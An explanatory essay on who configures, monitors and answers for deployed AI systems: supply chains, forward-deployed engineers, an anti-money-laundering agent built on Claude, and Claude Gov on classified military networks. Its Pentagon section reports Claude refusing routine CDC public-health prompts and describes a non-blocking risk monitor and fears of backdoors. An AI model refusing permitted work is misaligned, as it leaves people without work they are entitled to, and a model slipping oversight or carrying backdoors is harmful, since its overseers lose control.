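# Who operates AI systems in government and business: vendors, embedded engineers, integrators and their responsibility for safety

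## Who does what in an AI deployment

Companies and public bodies seldom build the whole of an AI system they use. One firm trains the model, another may run it on its computers, a third may connect it to the customer's records, and the customer's own staff use the result. Researchers call this arrangement the AI supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model developers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The count includes investors and competitors as well as suppliers, and it misses private deals, so it describes the industry better than it describes any one customer's chain.

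The provider is the firm that develops an AI model or system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, or customer, is the organisation that uses it in its own work. The European Union's AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer" somewhat differently. Between the two there is often an integrator, a firm that builds the model into a larger product or into the customer's systems. An operator is anyone who can actually configure, watch or stop the running system, regardless of their title in the contract.

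### The parts of a deployment

In a hypothetical deployment, a state agency that pays unemployment benefits wants an assistant that answers applicants' questions online, checks which documents they have sent, and drafts letters for caseworkers to approve. The agency hires an integrator, which builds the assistant on a model from a large AI company.

The first part of a deployment is the trained model, which the provider controls. Training fixes most of what the model can do and how it tends to respond before the agency gets access to it. The agency can choose a different model, and some providers sell tools for customising one, but customers ordinarily use the model without changing it.

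Hosting means running the model on computers. Usually, the customer's software sends each request over a network to the provider's machines and gets an answer back. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this arrangement AI "as a service" in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. The provider keeps control of the underlying system even while thousands of customers use it for different purposes. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft offer other developers' models as well as their own, so the host and the developer may be different firms. Oversight depends heavily on who hosts the model, because whoever runs the machines can usually switch the service off or move it to a new version of the model, and can often read the records of inputs and outputs. A provider whose model runs on a customer's closed network may be unable to do any of this.

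The safety stack is the set of filters, monitors and rules around the model that detect or block unwanted use. Providers usually run some of it, and hosts, integrators and customers can add to it. Much of it targets misuse that looks the same in every deployment, such as requests for help with weapons. Filters for that kind of misuse can't catch a polite, lawful statement that gets the agency's benefit rules wrong.

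Integration connects the model to the applicant database, the document store and the system that sends letters. The integrator's engineers normally do this with the agency's IT staff, who must grant access. The connections determine whether the assistant can only read a file or also change it, and whether a letter goes straight out or waits for a caseworker. These limits matter more when the system is an agent, software that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through other programs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as having "solution autonomy", meaning that the human user still sets the goal but the system decides how to reach it.

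Configuration covers everything set after training that changes what the system does, including data sources, thresholds, tool permissions and filters. An important part is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each request. The provider, integrator and customer may each write part of this prompt.

Suppose the integrator's first system prompt tells the assistant to list the other evidence the agency accepts when an applicant lacks a document. Managers at the agency complain that conversations run too long, so an engineer replaces this with a shorter instruction to say that the application cannot proceed without the document. The next day, a man whose employer shut down without giving him a final payslip asks what to do. The assistant tells him that his application cannot proceed, and he gives up. Under the original instruction, it would have told him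 that the agency accepts bank statements instead.

Nothing else has changed, including the model and the hosting, and no filter reacts to the answer. The agency's weekly figures even improve, because conversations are shorter and fewer applications are waiting. If the agency later looks into the complaint, it may not find the line. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts as a source of bias, explains that each organisation in the chain can add prompts that significantly alter a model's behaviour, but can see only its own.

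The last part is daily use, which involves the agency's staff and the public. A caseworker opens a draft letter closing the man's application, reads that he supplied no payslip, and approves it, though she could have refused. Reed and colleagues warn of "a clear risk" that people in her position stop exercising independent judgement and rubber-stamp what the system suggests. The man is what they call a recipient, someone who experiences the system's action but had no part in producing it.

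In practice, one organisation often holds several roles at once, as Cen and colleagues point out. They give the example of OpenAI, a research laboratory that also supplies models and runs its own chatbot. The parts of a deployment therefore do not always correspond to separate companies.

### The forward-deployed engineer

A forward-deployed engineer comes from a vendor, integrator or subcontractor and builds or configures a system inside the customer's organisation. The data-analysis company Palantir did more than any other to shape the role. It called these engineers "Deltas" and until 2016 had more of them than software engineers, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). A former Palantir engineer told Orosz about working on the final assembly line at Airbus, and about colleagues at sites cut off from outside networks. Palantir also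 sent such engineers to American military installations, according to MarketScale, which cites CNBC's account of the company's 2020 prospectus.

OpenAI's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* describes an engineer who embeds with defence, intelligence and other federal customers and owns technical delivery "from first prototype to stable production". The engineer works out what the customer needs, chooses what to build first, and writes code across the whole system where necessary. They also trade off scope, speed and quality, and send feedback from the field to OpenAI's research and product teams. Candidates need an active top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, or its equivalent, and must expect to travel up to half the time.

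These duties involve nearly every part of the benefits assistant directly, and the training of the model indirectly, through feedback. None of the eleven listed duties is safety testing or incident handling. The closest match is a trait OpenAI hopes to find in applicants, that they "spot risks early, adjust without slowing down". Other people at OpenAI may well do the safety work, but the person who sees the customer's system most closely has a job description focused on delivery.

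The Spanish bank BBVA gives some idea of how much such an engineer can change. Its risk team had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer joined them. Zhao (赵) reports in *全力推动企业部署AI*, a Chinese-language article drawing on the Wall Street Journal, that the engineer proposed a new design in which some AI agents check the output of others, and that accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. BBVA is also an investor in OpenAI's deployment business, so it is not a neutral source. Somebody also has to decide whether a tool with 80% accuracy is good enough to inform lending, and the engineer who built it and the bank that uses it can easily each leave that decision to the other.

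Consultants also work on customers' premises, and the two jobs can overlap. Usually a consultant studies the business and makes recommendations, while a forward-deployed engineer writes software that goes into production. Amazon makes this distinction when selling its own service, which it contrasts with consulting that "assesses, recommends, and treats each deployment as a standalone project". According to Orosz, employers also usually expect forward-deployed engineers to contribute to the vendor's core product, and at some firms they alternate between customer teams and product teams. This difference matters more for oversight, because what the engineers learn at one customer can affect what every customer gets.

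A technical support engineer repairs an existing product, usually from outside the customer's organization and after somebody has reported a fault, whereas a forward-deployed engineer starts work before the system exists and helps decide what it will be.

*Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026) gives an example of how feedback from a customer's project reaches OpenAI's research team. OpenAI's engineers were helping a Japanese customer move old software into newer languages, and found that a model kept making simple mistakes when converting COBOL, an older language, to Java. They asked the research team for more training data on that type of conversion. Colin Jarvis, who runs the group, told Ojstersek that the engineers try to identify the kind of task on which the model struggles, rather than simply pass along the customer's problem. He also said that a good engineer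 should ideally become unnecessary to the customer. The customer would then have to run the system without the person who did most to build it.

### Who employs the engineers

An engineer working in an agency's office may be employed by the model's developer, a company the developer partly owns, a consultancy or a subcontractor. These arrangements can look the same to agency staff, but they differ in who vets and instructs the engineer, and whom the engineer tells first when something looks wrong. In 2026 the large AI and cloud companies expanded most of these arrangements.

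On 4 May, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a new services company with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes its engineers working with the new firm's engineers to build systems for mid-sized companies such as community banks and regional health systems. The venture took the name Ode with Anthropic on 15 July. Hellman & Friedman (2026) describe it as a standalone company whose core is Anthropic engineers and the staff of Fractional AI, a services firm sold in May. An Ode customer may therefore have people from two employers working on one system.

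OpenAI kept more control, launching the OpenAI Deployment Company on 11 May as a separate unit that it majority-owns and controls (OpenAI, 2026). The unit had more than $4 billion of initial investment, from investors including the consultancies Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey. At the same time, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm, to give the unit a starting staff of about 150, though the purchase still needed regulatory approval. A second purchase, of the applied-AI firm Northslope, followed in July (Axios, *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, 2026). Ojstersek reports that by August the Deployment Company had about 200 people and OpenAI's internal group about 140. Zhao writes that OpenAI temporarily lends some of the internal group to the Deployment Company.

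Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, followed on 30 June with a $1 billion engineering organisation. On 2 July Microsoft announced the Microsoft Frontier Company, which it said would have $2.5 billion in investment and 6,000 "industry and engineering experts". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, counts salespeople among the 6,000 and could not tell whether the $2.5 billion was new money. Both companies also do this kind of engineering through other firms. Microsoft names Accenture, Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC as partners, and AWS is extending its programme to engineers inside consulting firms (Pinapala, *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*). These engineers hold AWS credentials but are employed by the consulting firms.

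The programmes differ on what happens after the build, which affects who operates the system. Quartz (2026) reports that AWS sends five or six engineers for roughly 45 days. Amazon says that the customer's engineers progress from observers to "autonomous operators" and keep the documentation and the running system in their own AWS account. Anthropic describes supporting customers over the long term, and Microsoft describes continuously improving their systems. Control of the configuration should pass to the customer within weeks under the AWS plan, whereas in a long engagement the vendor's staff may go on adjusting the system for years. However, these are sales descriptions, and a customer's staff may formally be operators well before they can diagnose a fault alone.

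### Responsibility among many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that nobody can say which of them is responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. As Cobbe and colleagues summarise her argument, groups and organisations produce computer systems, often using components that others developed. The benefits assistant has this problem. A manager asked for shorter conversations, an engineer wrote the new line, and a caseworker approved the letter, and each action seemed reasonable to the person who took it.

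*What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, reports two of Thompson's remedies: adding bodies with a duty of oversight, and assigning conflicting responsibilities to different parties. At the agency, one team would then have to shorten conversations, and a different team would check whether applicants get correct advice.

Thompson's officials all worked for the same government, but Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI services spread the many hands over many organisations, each controlling its own component and depending on the others. They treat accountability as a procedure in which somebody explains their conduct to a body, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. The procedure fails if nobody knows enough to give the explanation. They are therefore interested in the "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a party cannot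 see who else is involved or what they do. A party may understand little about others only one or two steps away. The provider of the agency's model might see an integrator's payments and requests but never learn that a benefits agency is involved. Cobbe and colleagues allow that a single organisation may still be the right one to hold to account, but conclude that finding it takes much more work.

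A limited view also affects what people feel responsible for. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that they often regarded questions about harm as outside their agency, capability or responsibility. This is partly because of modularity, the common engineering practice of building from components without needing to know how they work inside. According to a summary of the study from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, modularity makes it hard to know how others collected the data upstream or will misuse the product downstream, and people who cannot know these things find it hard to feel responsible for them. The sample is too small to show how common this attitude is, but the interviews show that it can arise without bad faith.

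Forward-deployed engineers might partly solve this problem. They know the model's weaknesses and watch the caseworkers at their desks, so they see more of the deployment than almost anyone else in the chain. But each one adds another person to that chain, possibly from yet another employer, and their knowledge leaves when they do unless somebody has written it down. The manuals and diagrams that AWS promises its customers would help, but a manual is meant for running the system and is less likely to include the reason an engineer deleted a particular line.

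When the chain is hard to see, blame tends to fall on the most visible person. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied accidents involving automated systems, including aircraft autopilots, called that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over what happened takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. At the agency, that person would be the caseworker, because her name is on the letter. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine categories of conditions under which accountability for AI fails, including the shifting of blame onto end users or the AI system itself.

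Reed and colleagues propose a way to divide responsibility that avoids both blaming nobody and blaming the clerk closest to the failure. They start from what each party knows. Developers know their models' limits but not how customers will use the models. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically able than its developer, but they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. Users know their own purposes best but may not know about faults that others found earlier in the chain. Suppliers may withhold this knowledge for commercial reasons or may not have it, and some risks arise only when several components work together. Reed and colleagues would therefore allocate responsibility according to "each actor's contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity", while keeping the regulated organisation that uses the system primarily responsible.

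The four tests give fairly clear results in the case of the man without a payslip. The engineer contributed the faulty line, and the manager contributed the reason for it. Only the agency knew for certain that bank statements were acceptable. The integrator controlled the prompt, but the agency could have insisted on approving changes to it. The agency could also have prevented the error most easily, by trying the new version on a few dozen typical applicants before release. The model's developer scores low on every test, and the caseworker scores not much higher.

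This only works if somebody can establish who changed the line, when, and at whose request, and the accountability horizon hides those facts. Shared responsibility can also let each firm excuse itself by pointing to the next firm's share, which is presumably why Reed and colleagues leave the main burden on the user. (Microsoft, a large supplier, funded their research, though their proposal to bring suppliers within the scope of regulation does not favour it.) *What's my role?* reports a further excuse, that errors in machine learning are inevitable, and recommends building responsibilities into organisations while they are still developing the system.

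### Four questions for any deployment

Contracts and job titles are a poor guide to any of this. Four questions about the running system come closer.

1. **Who could configure the system?** The answer includes everyone with the access to change its instructions, data sources, permissions, thresholds or filters, whether or not the contract mentions them.
2. **Who could see what it did?** A right to inspect records counts for little if nobody keeps them, or if the person reading them cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.
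3. **Who could stop it?** Cutting off a model, withdrawing one permission and overruling a single decision are different powers, and different parties may hold them.
4. **Who answered when it went wrong?** Answering means explaining what happened to somebody with the power to impose consequences, and then bearing them.

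## Anthropic's engineers at FIS and the banks that use the result

FIS, an American financial technology company, keeps records of payments, deposits and loans for thousands of banks and other institutions. On 4 May 2026 it announced that Anthropic engineers were working inside the company to design an agent for investigating possible money laundering. Bank of Montreal (BMO) and Amalgamated Bank, a much smaller American bank, were to be among the first to use it. Because the engineers work at FIS, a bank that buys the agent may never meet them.

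### What the agent does

American banks have a legal duty to look for signs of money laundering. Monitoring software checks transactions and raises an alert when something looks unusual, though most alerts turn out to involve innocent activity. An investigator then gathers account histories, customer documents and earlier alerts, often from separate systems, and decides whether to close the alert or escalate it. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the US Treasury.

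When a case opens, the agent that FIS (2026) describes takes over collecting evidence from the bank's systems. It compares the activity with known money-laundering patterns and puts the highest-risk cases in front of an investigator. FIS also expects fewer false alarms and better-written reports. In one passage of the announcement, FIS forecasts that investigations will shrink "from hours to minutes", and in another, "from days to minutes". It gives no measurement for either forecast.

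Anthropic's model, Claude, does the reasoning, and FIS supplies the data platform, deployment infrastructure and audit records. Anthropic's engineers are co-designing this first agent with FIS and helping to set up methods for evaluating it. They are also supposed to pass on enough knowledge for FIS to build later agents on its own. These would cover credit decisions, customer onboarding, fraud prevention and deposit retention.

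FIS promises that client data will stay within infrastructure it controls "at all times", but does not say where Claude runs. Taken literally, the promise means that Claude runs in an environment FIS controls, perhaps rented from a cloud company, rather than on Anthropic's ordinary service. A bank would want this in writing, because each request to the model may contain a customer's financial history.

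Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, says in the announcement that "every decision stays with the investigator". But the investigator now works from a file and a risk ranking that the agent produced. She can overrule a poor summary more easily than she can notice a document the agent never fetched. Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success in this work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated findings. Investigators presumably learn that partly by assembling evidence themselves, which the agent now does for them.

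Human control may also loosen over time, as people move from making each decision to overseeing those made by AI. At a banking conference in November, FIS's chief executive, Stephanie Ferris, said she expected people to oversee AI decisions even when individual steps run without human review, according to PYMNTS's *FIS CEO Says AI Raises the Stakes for Trust in Financial Services* (2026). She was talking about AI in banking generally.

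FIS put the agent on sale on 16 October under a new name, the AML (anti-money-laundering) Investigations Agent. The company's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, credits the work to FIS "with support from Anthropic". FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026) calls the agent "Anthropic-built" and reports that any US bank can buy it, including those that are not FIS clients. The difference over who built the agent would matter to a bank trying to find out who had designed a faulty part. The commercial launch does not establish that BMO or Amalgamated now uses the agent on live cases.

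### The duties that stay with the bank

A bank that buys the agent still has to detect and report suspicious activity itself. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the three main federal bank regulators, issued joint guidance on relationships with outside suppliers. They expect a bank to investigate a supplier before signing, including how heavily it relies on subcontractors, and to monitor its performance afterwards. The contract should normally give the bank a right to audit, specify when the supplier must disclose or seek approval for a subcontractor, and let the bank move the work elsewhere without disruption.

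This is guidance, so it does not require specific contract clauses, and a small bank may lack the bargaining power to get them. In that case, the regulators expect the bank to understand what it failed to get and decide whether it can accept the risk. With the FIS agent, Anthropic is in effect the subcontractor. A bank could audit Anthropic only to the extent that FIS had secured that right in its own contract with Anthropic. The Bank Service Company Act also lets regulators examine services that a firm like FIS performs for banks.

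The risk that the agent's conclusions are wrong is a form of model risk, and American regulators have recently narrowed their guidance on it. From 2011 the main guidance was SR 11-7, which called for people independent of a model's developers to validate it by examining its design, monitoring its performance and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. Banks had to validate purchased models too, and to ask suppliers for evidence of testing when they could not inspect how a model worked.

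The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, seventeen days before FIS announced its agent. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering systems, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) records. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank might therefore apply the guidance to an older statistical model that raises alerts but not to the Claude-based agent that investigates them.

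Even where the guidance applies, it is weaker than a rule. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which includes BMO's American bank but not Amalgamated. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, but they will act when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

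Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell point out that general expectations about governance and risk management still apply to the excluded tools, and that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. Until there is more specific guidance, each bank has to decide for itself how much validation an agent needs, which is the complaint in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). By contrast, Canada's banking supervisor, which oversees BMO's parent company, expressly covers AI in its revised guideline on model risk, which takes effect in May 2027.

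In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, legally requires banks to test their technology and to record, test, approve and verify changes to it. When a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisors full rights of inspection and audit. It must also state whether the supplier may subcontract the work and on what conditions, and provide a transition period so that the bank can leave the supplier without interrupting its business.

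DORA would matter to FIS if it sold the agent to European banks. European supervisors put FIS on their first list of critical technology suppliers in November 2025, which brought the company under their direct oversight. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on that list. DORA mainly concerns security and continuity, however, and has no equivalent of SR 11-7's validation. A bank could comply with it in full while running an agent that never breaks down and regularly misses money laundering. (The EU's AI Act has separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk.)

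### A wrongly closed alert

In a hypothetical case, an American bank buys a similar agent from a software firm where an engineer from the model's developer is working. The bank goes further than FIS's announced design by letting the agent close alerts that it rates as low risk. Investigators check a small sample each week.

Under its instructions, the agent escalates an alert whenever the customer's documents do not explain the movement of money. Investigators complain that it keeps sending them seasonal businesses they have already cleared. The engineer adds a line telling the agent to treat activity as low risk if investigators have closed similar alerts on the same customer. She tests the new wording on thirty old alerts that investigators had closed, and the agent correctly closes all of them. The test included no alerts that investigators had escalated, so she cannot tell from it whether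 the agent will now close alerts it should escalate.

Nine days later the monitoring software raises an alert on a fruit wholesaler. Cash has been deposited at branches in six states, and most of it was sent within a day to a company registered the previous month. Investigators have cleared the wholesaler twice before, both times after a busy harvest. The agent finds those two decisions, rates the new activity as low risk and closes the alert. The weekly sample does not include this alert. Five months later the bank receives a subpoena about the new company, and someone at the bank opens the file.

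At first the file looks sound. Every statement in the agent's summary links to a genuine record, much as FIS promises for its own agent. Those links establish what evidence the agent relied on, but not why two old decisions outweighed cash from six states. To find that out, the bank needs records from several organisations:

| Record | What it would help establish | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
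| The alert, transactions and customer file as they stood that day | Whether the warning signs were visible | The bank, or the software firm if it runs the bank's main systems |
| A log of the agent's searches and their results | Whether a failed connection hid evidence | The software firm |
| The full text sent to the model, its reply and the model version | Which instructions applied to this alert | The software firm; the developer or host may briefly keep a copy |
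| The history of changes to the instructions | Who added the line, and when | The software firm |
| The request for the change, its approval and related messages | Why the engineer made it, and who agreed | The bank, the software firm and the engineer's employer, each in part |
| The thirty test cases and their results | Whether better testing would have caught the error | The software firm, or only the engineer |
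| The setting that allows automatic closure | Why no investigator saw the alert first | The bank and the software firm |
| Notes on updates to the model | Whether the model changed at about the same time | The developer |

With these records, an analyst can rerun the alert. She keeps the evidence and model version the same, changes only the instructions, and runs the alert perhaps twenty times with each set of instructions because a model's answers vary. If the agent escalates the alert nineteen times under the old instructions and twice under the new ones, the added line is very probably the cause. If it closes the alert under both, she has to look at the model or the evidence. The test works properly only while that model version is available, and the developer usually decides when to retire it.

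The bank would then have to recheck every alert the agent has closed since that Tuesday. The software firm may have given the same line to other banks. Only the firm would know which ones, and those banks would have no reason to check until the firm told them.

American law does little to ensure that these records exist. Banks must keep suspicious activity reports and the supporting documents for five years, but in October 2025 the Treasury and the bank regulators confirmed that no rule requires a bank to document a decision not to file a report. Banks therefore have the least obligation to record their reasons when they wrongly close an alert, which is when those reasons matter most. A bank's contract can fill this gap if it requires a history of the instructions given to the agent as well as the agent's decisions.

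### Who pays for the mistake

The regulator will question the bank and impose any penalty on it. These penalties can be very large. In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls, though no AI agent was involved.

The AI vendors would bear little of such a loss under their standard terms. The business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 both made the customer responsible for checking whether outputs were accurate and suitable for its purpose, with human review where appropriate. Both offered an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of certain intellectual property claims by outsiders. It would help a customer accused of copyright infringement, but not a bank that had missed money laundering. Both also excluded indirect losses such as lost profits and, with some exceptions, capped each side's liability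 at the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months.

The bank in the example has no contract with the developer, so it would have to claim against the software firm. Suppose it pays that firm $600,000 a year under a similar cap, and rechecking the closed alerts costs $4 million. The bank could recover at most 15% of that cost, and only if it proved that the firm was at fault. The firm could then try to recover what it paid the bank from the developer, subject to another cap. Large customers negotiate better terms. Neither FIS nor Anthropic has published their contract.

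The claim is more complicated here because the developer's own engineer wrote the faulty line while working on site. Standard terms mainly deal with access to a model, and they make sense if the customer decides how to use it. Companies usually cover on-site work in a separate agreement, often called a statement of work, which can set a standard of care, acceptance tests and a different liability cap. Without one, the developer could argue that the line became the software firm's responsibility once the firm released it. Insurance may not cover the remaining loss either. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found significant gaps in standard policies for claims involving generative AI.

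### The engineer's divided interests

There is a good case for involving the developer's engineer. She has probably seen the same model fail at other customers, and knows that it may give too much weight to an earlier human decision or write a confident summary of an incomplete file. FIS's compliance staff know far more about money laundering but would take months to learn this about Claude, perhaps through their own mistakes. She can also report faults to the people who train the model, as OpenAI's engineers did with COBOL. Anthropic also has its own reason to want the agent to work well, because FIS plans to build a series of agents on Claude and a scandal over the first would put the rest at risk.

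Her employer also earns money when banks use the model, and her own success probably depends on getting the agent into use. A slow or cautious launch is visible immediately, but missed money laundering may take years to come to light, if it ever does, and by then she may be working for another customer. This matters even if she is careful, because she hears investigators' complaints about too many alerts within the week but gets no complaints about laundering that nobody has noticed.

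The same pressure may already affect how FIS measures success. In May it said it would evaluate the agent on cost per case, low-value manual work and the time taken to review a case. An agent that wrongly closed difficult alerts could improve on all three. The announcement also mentions better investigations, and FIS may well test for missed cases, but it did not list them among these measures. Anthropic's engineers are also helping to establish the evaluation methods for FIS's later agents, so anything those methods fail to measure could also go unnoticed in decisions about credit.

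Moving the engineer onto FIS's payroll would not remove the conflict. FIS wants to sell the agent, and a bank's compliance department wants to clear its backlog. SR 11-7 offered a more useful answer, "effective challenge", which meant criticism from people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. The embedded engineer has the competence and influence, but the bank's validators are more likely to have the right incentives. However, the validators may not be able to see the instructions, and in their current guidance, regulators no longer tell them to validate this kind of system.

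A bank can still demand a fairly cheap test before it accepts the agent and after every change to the instructions. It can take several hundred old alerts that its investigators escalated, remove the outcomes, and count how many the agent would close. The engineer can help interpret the results, but someone at the bank with no stake in the launch date should choose the alerts and decide how many misses are too many.

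## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks: a supplier that cannot see or change its model

The Department of Defense and its contractors ran Anthropic's Claude on the American military's classified networks, where Anthropic could not see what they asked it or change how it answered. The customer held the records, whereas a bank that buys the FIS agent depends on its suppliers for most of the records it would need after a mistake.

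The details became public through a lawsuit. Early in 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes how the arrangement worked, relying largely on formal statements by two Anthropic executives. The government offered no evidence to contradict those statements, so Lin treated the technical facts as undisputed, which is weaker confirmation than an outside inspection.

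### What Anthropic handed over

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Other defence contractors built Claude into their own products.

Anthropic's part largely ended when it delivered the model. A trained model is a large set of numbers that do not change when it answers questions. Before a new model was used, the department and outside cloud companies tested its security and behaviour. They gave it prompts resembling real tasks and compared its answers with baseline results and answers from people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, though it responded to the department's feedback. After approval, it could not read prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it had to train a new model,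 which the department would then test.

For the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and binds users to a usage policy. The safeguards on Claude Gov were much weaker. A monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The scores could help only if someone at the department or one of its contractors looked at them.

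The usage policy for military work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Lin called it "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

Suppose an analyst had loaded the phone locations of 50,000 Americans and asked Claude to identify who attended a protest. Claude might have refused because of its training. If it had complied, Anthropic would have received no alert and could not have cut off the analyst's access. Anthropic would have learned of the breach only if somebody told it, and could then have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model.

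The department and its contractors were therefore the operators. They could watch the model and stop it, and presumably they also wrote its instructions and chose its data. This arrangement protects military secrets, but it makes incidents harder to explain. If Claude had left a warning out of an intelligence summary, an investigator would have needed the prompt and source documents from the department and details of the model's training from Anthropic. Neither party could have obtained the other's information on its own.

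The department did not appear to worry about this arrangement for some time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Lin found no record of the department identifying a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

### The wrong version at the CDC

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The CDC was using the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Caution may be warranted when an anonymous member of the public asks how a dangerous pathogen spreads, so a model set up for the public can easily make the mistake of refusing an epidemiologist who asks the same question as part of routine work.

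When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. Lin found no evidence that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly, or that the CDC disliked the solution. The government's lawyers still repeatedly cited the incident as a reason to distrust the company.

It is better evidence of a mistake in deployment. The agency had a version whose limits suited a different group of users, and its own scientists would probably have discovered this with a day of trial questions. But the incident also partly supports the government's argument. Anthropic had set the limits for good reasons, but they unintentionally stopped legitimate public work, and the CDC needed outside help to remove them.

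Refusals might take longer to fix on a classified network. If a filter causes them, whoever runs the filter can adjust it. If training causes them, better instructions may help, but if they don't, the customer has to wait for another model or use a different supplier's.

### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for generative AI. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

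Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave reasons based partly on how the model behaved. He wrote to the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also feared that Claude, if used for surveillance, might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. The department held that elected and appointed officials, bound by law, should decide how the military uses its tools.

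On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. This turned a negotiation with one supplier into a general policy. On 24 February he met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to the military and indispensable to it, and this inconsistency later counted against the government in Lin's court.

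Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Within days, agencies with no role in warfare, including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, began to comply. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

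The written justification came after these announcements. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, signed a four-page memorandum, and Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

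Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. He wrote that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

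The first two fears do not match the arrangement Lin describes, because Anthropic had no connection it could use to disable a deployed model or feed it new data. Engineers do use "drift" for a real problem, in which a model's answers slowly become less accurate because the world changes while the model stays the same. The customer has to watch for this drift, since the supplier cannot see the answers.

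Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael had a fair practical objection, because a commander is unlikely to have time during an operation to wait for a company to answer the phone.

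His last complaint was that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to it. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model has little choice but to ask, but he treated the question as evidence of hostility.

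### Two laws and two courts

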